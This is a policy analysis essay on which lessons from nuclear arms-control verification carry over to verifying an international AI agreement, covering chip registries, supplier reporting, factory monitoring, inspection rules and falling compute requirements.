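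A cluster of chips uses electricity and data to train a model, which is a computer file. The owner can copy the file without using up any material an inspector could weigh, and Klyman and Piliero warn that very little can stop a model from spreading after its developer releases it. Inspectors who discover a secret enrichment plant can try to find out how much uranium it has produced and where that uranium went. But if they discover a secret cluster after it has trained a model, they may find all 10,000 chips while copies of the model are already running elsewhere.

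## Which lessons carry over to an AI agreement and which fail

Inspectors for an AI agreement would use purchase records mainly to find out where chips are and whether anyone has undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for decades, and several researchers have tried to apply that experience to AI. Some nuclear methods should work better with chips than they did with centrifuges. Others depended on conditions that held for Libya or Iran but would not for the United States and China.

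### What four proposals would require

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have verified promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear testing. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure, though a failure that stayed secret would not appear in this record. Weaker systems did fail, as when the IAEA's basic inspections missed secret nuclear work in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, rules on very large AI training runs would mostly raise problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

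Baker gives an example of how inspectors could account for AI chips. They would track chip factories' purchases of machines and materials, measure what the machines produce, and check goods leaving the site. They would then look for a random sample of the declared chips at data centers and storage sites.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require the most information. Within 120 days, countries would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. They would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. To find older chips, officials would collect several years of sales records from chip companies, server builders and distributors.

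*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) starts from 24 tools that the IAEA uses for state evaluation, its roughly yearly review of whether a country is keeping its nuclear commitments. Krawec proposes a public database of news, company announcements and shipping information about AI hardware, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Krawec also proposes a confidential inventory of all the hardware in each data center, but rates it as hard to achieve at present because no international body has the power to demand one.

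Tracking purchases matters least in the plan Harack, Trager and colleagues propose in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centers and algorithms improve quickly. Under those conditions, satellites and spies can show roughly how much a country is investing in chips and electricity, but reveal little about what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues would therefore install verification equipment inside data centers.

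| Proposal | What inspectors would learn about hardware | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Factories' purchases, output and shipments; the location of each chip | Secure inspection methods that protect secrets |
| Scher and colleagues | Past sales, current clusters, transfers and new production | The United States and China both take part |
| Krawec | Public shipping information now, full inventories later | A central body, for the inventories |
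| Harack and colleagues | The broad scale of investment in chips and power | Verification equipment in data centers |

### Why a buyer might tell the truth

Most of the evidence about tracking AI chips comes from export controls aimed at China. A Chinese buyer who admits where restricted servers are going will probably not get them, so the buyer gains nothing by being honest. A seller who asks too many questions may lose a large order, and one who reports a suspicious customer may have to explain earlier sales.

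An agreement that China helped to run would change these incentives. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials would normally approve chip sales between member countries, and owners could keep using declared chips for permitted work. A Chinese company that hid 10,000 chips would therefore risk losing chips it could have kept by registering them. The seller could report the order without losing the sale.

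Companies that already hold smuggled chips might still not declare them, because an honest entry in the register would be evidence of a crime and could expose their suppliers. The parties would probably have to promise not to punish anyone who declared such chips by a certain date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidize electricity at monitored sites. These measures would reduce the financial cost of declaring chips but not the fear of prosecution.

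The draft agreement also includes a rule that could discourage honest reports. The agreement's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered. China would thus be giving Washington a list of its data centers, with serial numbers that could help American officials trace smuggling routes. American companies would have similar worries about Chinese intelligence. If the United States kept its export controls on China while the agreement was in force, Chinese companies would have to assume that anything they declared could lead to new restrictions.

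Some restrictions would remain even between members. Selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, so Washington could still block the sale of a lithography machine to SMIC. China would therefore still have a reason to build its own machines, but it would have agreed to let inspectors monitor the factories that used them.

### Suppliers still see orders first

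Sales staff noticed some centrifuge orders before any government did, and companies that sell AI chips are in a similar position. Their position may be even better, because a chip designer has to order dies before it can sell finished chips. With access to those orders, inspectors could estimate how many chips to expect and then check where the chips went.

The people who see an order first may also profit most from it. Prosecutors allege that senior people at Super Micro overrode compliance staff who were rightly suspicious. A law that only required companies to report unusual orders would not have solved this problem, because the people accused of running the scheme would have had a say in what the company reported.

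Inspectors can reduce their dependence on one company's honesty by requiring the buyer and seller to report separately. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this for international shipments by requiring both the sending and receiving countries to coordinate with the technical body. Inspectors would also compare samples of sales records with the chips owners declared. A dishonest manager could still falsify one set of records, but would need help from the other side to make both sets agree.

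Voluntary reports could begin sooner. Governments already send the IAEA extra trade data, including shipping routes, and can do so more often than their agreements require. In the AI version that Krawec proposes, AI developers would instead publish information about audits, misuse and the computing power they use. That might build trust, but it would not help anyone find missing chips. A closer equivalent would be for chip sellers to report orders they had refused.

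Recruiting suppliers is therefore still good advice. It should work better under a shared agreement than under export controls, as long as the reports go to someone with no stake in the sale.

### The purchases around a cluster

A cluster needs networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips. The missing bearings and casings were good evidence against the CIA's theory about Iraq's tubes, so it makes sense to check whether a chip buyer is also acquiring the rest of a data center.

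Networking equipment may be the most informative of these goods. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. A company that bought 10,000 chips but only slow connections would have trouble using the chips for a large training run. Inspectors could require slow connections at sites meant to run only existing models. But Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train across distant data centers with little loss. If they do, slow connections would be weaker evidence that a company was not training large models.

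The other goods, such as transformers and cooling equipment, are too common to point to AI on their own, because hospitals and factories buy them too. A government could also add hidden chips to a data center that already had spare power and cooling, so a lack of new orders would be weak evidence that it had added none.

These purchases are more useful for checking a declaration. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s at a site but installs power and cooling equipment for 30 megawatts. The declared chips would need only about 10 megawatts, so the company is planning to expand, using the site for something else or hiding chips. The inventories that Krawec describes would help inspectors find such differences, because they would list memory, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips. Inspectors can thus use the whole set of purchases to help judge the size of a large cluster, but not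 to determine whether its use is forbidden.

### The few places where chips are made

Inspectors at AI chip factories would have a clear advantage over nuclear inspectors. Baker notes that the supply of advanced chips is highly concentrated, while the supply of uranium and nuclear equipment is relatively dispersed. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring where companies make logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and server assembly. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The parties could also limit total production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

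Under missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station 30 monitors outside certain assembly plants in the other country. The monitors checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, usually without entering the plant. Checking large vehicles would not be enough at a chip factory, because a briefcase could hold hundreds of dies. Inspectors would also need the production measurements that Baker suggests, along with records of the wafers and other materials the factory bought.

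Governments may resist inspections at the stage of production where their own companies lead. Baker notes that major uranium and thorium producers opposed IAEA checks on mining and ore processing. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States could similarly object to inspections of chipmaking, especially if they feared that China would learn trade secrets.

Nuclear diplomacy offers one way to reduce this resistance. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their civil industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants. Similarly, the United States and its partners could accept the same monitoring at TSMC that they wanted at SMIC. Taiwan's political status would complicate this, but Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, though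 it is not a party to the main nonproliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement. China would have to agree, and it might not, because it claims Taiwan as its territory.

For newly made chips, the most promising lesson from the nuclear experience is to control production. Inspectors can't control simple centrifuges this way, because too many workshops can make the parts. But controlling chip production works only if China opens its own factories to inspectors, and it does nothing about chips that have already left a factory.

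### Trade records as a reason to inspect

Trade records alone have rarely led the IAEA to a secret site. Baker identifies four countries where the agency investigated real undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began looking mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 war. Nearly all these investigations took place without an Additional Protocol in force, so they do not show how much inspectors with the protocol's broader powers could discover on their own.

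Trade records were more useful for testing a government's explanation. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, the Syrian agency stopped the remaining deliveries. The documents gave inspectors good reason to doubt Syria's explanation, although the barite did not prove that the building was a reactor.

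The same approach should work with chips. If a company says that 5,000 chips are in a declared data center but delivery records show that they went to a military base, inspectors can ask to visit without first guessing what the chips are for. Krawec recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and independent measurements, because someone who falsifies one kind of record may fail to change the others.

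Intelligence agencies can also be wrong, as the dispute over Iraq's tubes showed, or accuse a rival for political reasons. An inspection can settle the matter, but only if inspectors can get in. A serious weakness of the draft by Scher and colleagues is that its governing council would have to approve each inspection of a suspected site by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be some evidence of hidden chips, since an honest country would have less reason to object, but a country with military secrets might refuse even if it had none.

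The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country, more than the seven the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks. But in the invented AI server market described earlier, fewer than one alert in 100 pointed to a real violation. Inspectors who chose among such alerts at random would find a violation about once every five or six years, even if they used all 20 visits each year. They would need intelligence or further records to decide which alerts to inspect.

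Combining these kinds of evidence is worth copying, but the parties should change the approval rule so that a suspected country cannot veto its own inspection.

### Start keeping records before an agreement

The IAEA's present powers grew out of much weaker ones. Baker describes how the agency first inspected mainly research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and began looking seriously for secret ones only in the 1990s. Governments accepted stronger inspections more readily once they had experience with milder ones. Changes that the agency could make by majority vote came years sooner than those that each country had to ratify.

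Scher and colleagues propose a similar progression. Countries would begin by tracking chips at home and publishing limited information. The United States and China would then exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of their data centers before accepting any limit on AI. Harack and colleagues also see a need for preparation. They think nobody could yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but inspectors probably could after five years of serious effort.

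Starting early is risky because a weak system can last much longer than its designers intended. The negotiators of the IAEA's basic agreements assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites and that most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel cycle. They also expected governments to reject more intrusive inspections. These assumptions left a gap that remained open until the discovery of Iraq's program, and many countries had still not adopted the stronger rules when Baker wrote. An early chip registry should therefore let its managers add new types of chips and lower the reporting threshold without a new treaty.

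Even an imperfect registry would soon cover much of the world's computing power. If sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest 12 months would supply 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, and those sold in the latest 24 months 84 percent. A registry started two years before an agreement could therefore cover most of the total when the agreement took effect. Governments can start a registry without agreeing on a limit, and the work will be harder if they start later.

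### The same chips serve permitted work

Unlike an order for centrifuge rotors, an order for AI chips shows only that the buyer wants computing power. Even an order for 100,000 chips, which few organizations need, is not necessarily a warning sign, because companies with many customers need large clusters just to run their existing models.

An agreement can partly avoid the problem by making an undeclared cluster a breach in itself, just as the procurement channel for Iran made unapproved sales a breach. This works for a rule about who may hold chips, but not for a limit on training.

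To enforce the training limit, inspectors would need to know what happened inside the data center. Scher and colleagues would require the owner to submit the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it began. Afterward, inspectors could repeat some of the declared calculations to see whether the results matched. If they could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Sales records would help inspectors decide which buildings to monitor, but would not replace any of these checks.

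Watching for large training runs may not be enough either, because running an existing model can also be dangerous if the model can do research that leads to more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of contributing much to such research. If newer models are, inspectors would need to know what tasks the models were performing, which they could not learn from purchase records. Nuclear analysts' habit of inferring a buyer's purpose from an order therefore does not carry over.

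### When both parties make their own chips

Foreign companies' records were useful in the nuclear cases because the suspected country could not alter them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would need information from companies in the country they were inspecting, because companies in both countries design chips and China also makes some of its own. American inspectors would have to learn about many Chinese chips from Huawei and SMIC, and Chinese inspectors would need information from Nvidia.

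American purchases of chip parts may be easier to track than Chinese ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the dies that American chip designers use, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, so foreign companies have records of much of what American designers buy. If China made both the dies and the memory for a chip, foreign suppliers might not know that the chip existed. But China may distrust records from Taiwan and South Korea, which both rely on American military support.

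Scher and colleagues would have each government verify the other's compliance, using its own intelligence services and the agreement's shared information, instead of relying on suppliers or a neutral agency alone. Both governments would also offer protection and asylum to people who reported violations. A secret program needs technicians, builders and equipment sellers, any of whom might talk, but the government running it can threaten their families or choose workers who are unlikely to defect.

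Official declarations can help even if a government lies. Baker explains that a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Suppose China reported only that it had 2 million chips. The United States would have to know about nearly all of China's sites to show that the number was wrong. If China instead reported the number at each site, inspectors could disprove the declaration by finding an extra 5,000 chips in one building.

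Relying on outside suppliers therefore fails for chips that China makes itself, so inspectors would need direct access to Chinese factories and data centers. This is a much larger political demand than asking a German pump maker for its sales records, but China would get similar access in return.

### Millions of chips already exist

Companies sold millions of AI chips before any agreement, so inspectors would have to account for existing chips as well as new ones. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea, where their first check of the country's declaration found that it had processed more plutonium than it had reported. But nuclear material can leave traces that inspectors can collect, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. An empty room that once held 10,000 chips may contain no similar evidence of them.

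Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are outside the monitoring system, not on their share of the total. They are responding to some people's claim that the older chips will soon stop mattering because companies make so many new ones. If 5 million H100-equivalents remained unregistered while the world's total grew to 100 million, they would be only 5 percent of the total but enough for 500 clusters of 10,000.

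Officials could find the largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues expect them to start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and register clusters of 1,000 by the tenth. Clusters of 100 would take until day 100, and those of 16 until the second year. This schedule conflicts with their draft treaty, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16. The longer schedule seems more realistic for small clusters, but it would also give dishonest owners more time to move them.

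Old sales records would help because even a secret government program has probably bought chips through ordinary channels. Scher and colleagues rate such records as very useful for checking another country, even for finding clusters of only 16 chips. That seems optimistic, because the records may name the first buyer, but a reseller may have gone out of business or sold the chips to someone who used a false name. Estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, so inspectors could not reliably calculate the number of undeclared chips by subtracting declared chips from sales.

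Older chips eventually break or become too expensive to run. Scher and colleagues put the usual working life at only a few years, so an unregistered stock would gradually shrink if nobody added to it. They would also count broken chips as working until inspectors confirmed their destruction.

Nuclear inspectors could often treat a new foreign order as an important addition to a small program. That approach fails with AI chips because a country may already have enough to break the agreement without buying more.

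### The user may be in another country

A centrifuge has to be in the same place as the uranium, but a developer can train a model on rented chips in another country. The purchase record then shows who owns the chips and perhaps where they are, but not who uses them. American export rules on remote access are meant to close this gap by making some exporters consider who a data center's customers are.

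Remote access would be less of a loophole under a shared agreement than under export controls. Inspectors would monitor the chips, so a forbidden training run would be a violation wherever the customer was. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let countries outside the agreement rent monitored chips inside it, although members could later forbid this. Remote use would probably become more common, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them over a network.

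Inspectors would still need to know who the customers were. A developer could divide a training run of 10^24 FLOP into 200 jobs of 5 × 10^21, each continuing from the model that the previous job had saved. Every job would be below the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22. Inspectors would have to connect the 200 jobs to discover the full run, even if the developer had rented the chips under many company names. This is the old problem of split orders, but a cloud company's customer records would be more useful here than the chipmaker's sales records.

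The agreement would also have to deal with data centers in countries that did not join. Scher and colleagues propose that members normally refuse to sell chips to those countries, but some already have large clusters and could rent them out. Members could ban their own companies from using those clusters, though it would be hard to catch a company that paid through a foreign partner.

Negotiators should therefore not assume that whoever buys the chips also uses them. At monitored sites, customer records can identify many of the users, because operators have little reason to hide customers whose work is allowed.

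### A limit that keeps falling

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, but Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer using the same type of chip and the same training time would need fewer chips each year, as the table shows.

| Years from now | Chips needed for a result that takes 100,000 today | Chips needed for a result that takes 10,000 today |
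|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 11,000 | about 1,100 |
| 4 | about 1,200 | about 120 |
| 6 | about 140 | about 14 |
| 8 | about 15 | 1 or 2 |

Satellites can reliably find only clusters of roughly 10,000 H100s or more. The cluster needed to match 100,000 of today's chips would shrink below that size in a little over two years. After about eight years, it would be smaller than the draft's limit of 16 and could legally stay outside a monitored facility.

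The falling requirement also makes old chips more dangerous. Suppose half of a hidden stock breaks down within two years, while the number of chips needed for a given result falls to a ninth. The remaining chips could then produce results that would have required 4.5 times the original stock with the older methods.

The trend could slow, especially if the parties stopped research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban it, and would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so officials might be able to keep track of many of them. But a small group could work on new ideas with ordinary computers, and records of chip purchases would not reveal this work. Even one discovery can matter a great deal, and the transformer,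 the basic design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven.

Negotiators could instead lower the limit as methods improved. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States or China could therefore stop a lower limit from becoming permanent. If the limit fell far enough, it would also cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could monitor those, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

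An AI agreement therefore can't borrow the idea of a fixed dangerous quantity from nuclear inspections. Tracking large clusters could help governments for several years. But hardware records would gradually become less useful if algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, even if inspectors accounted for every new chip.
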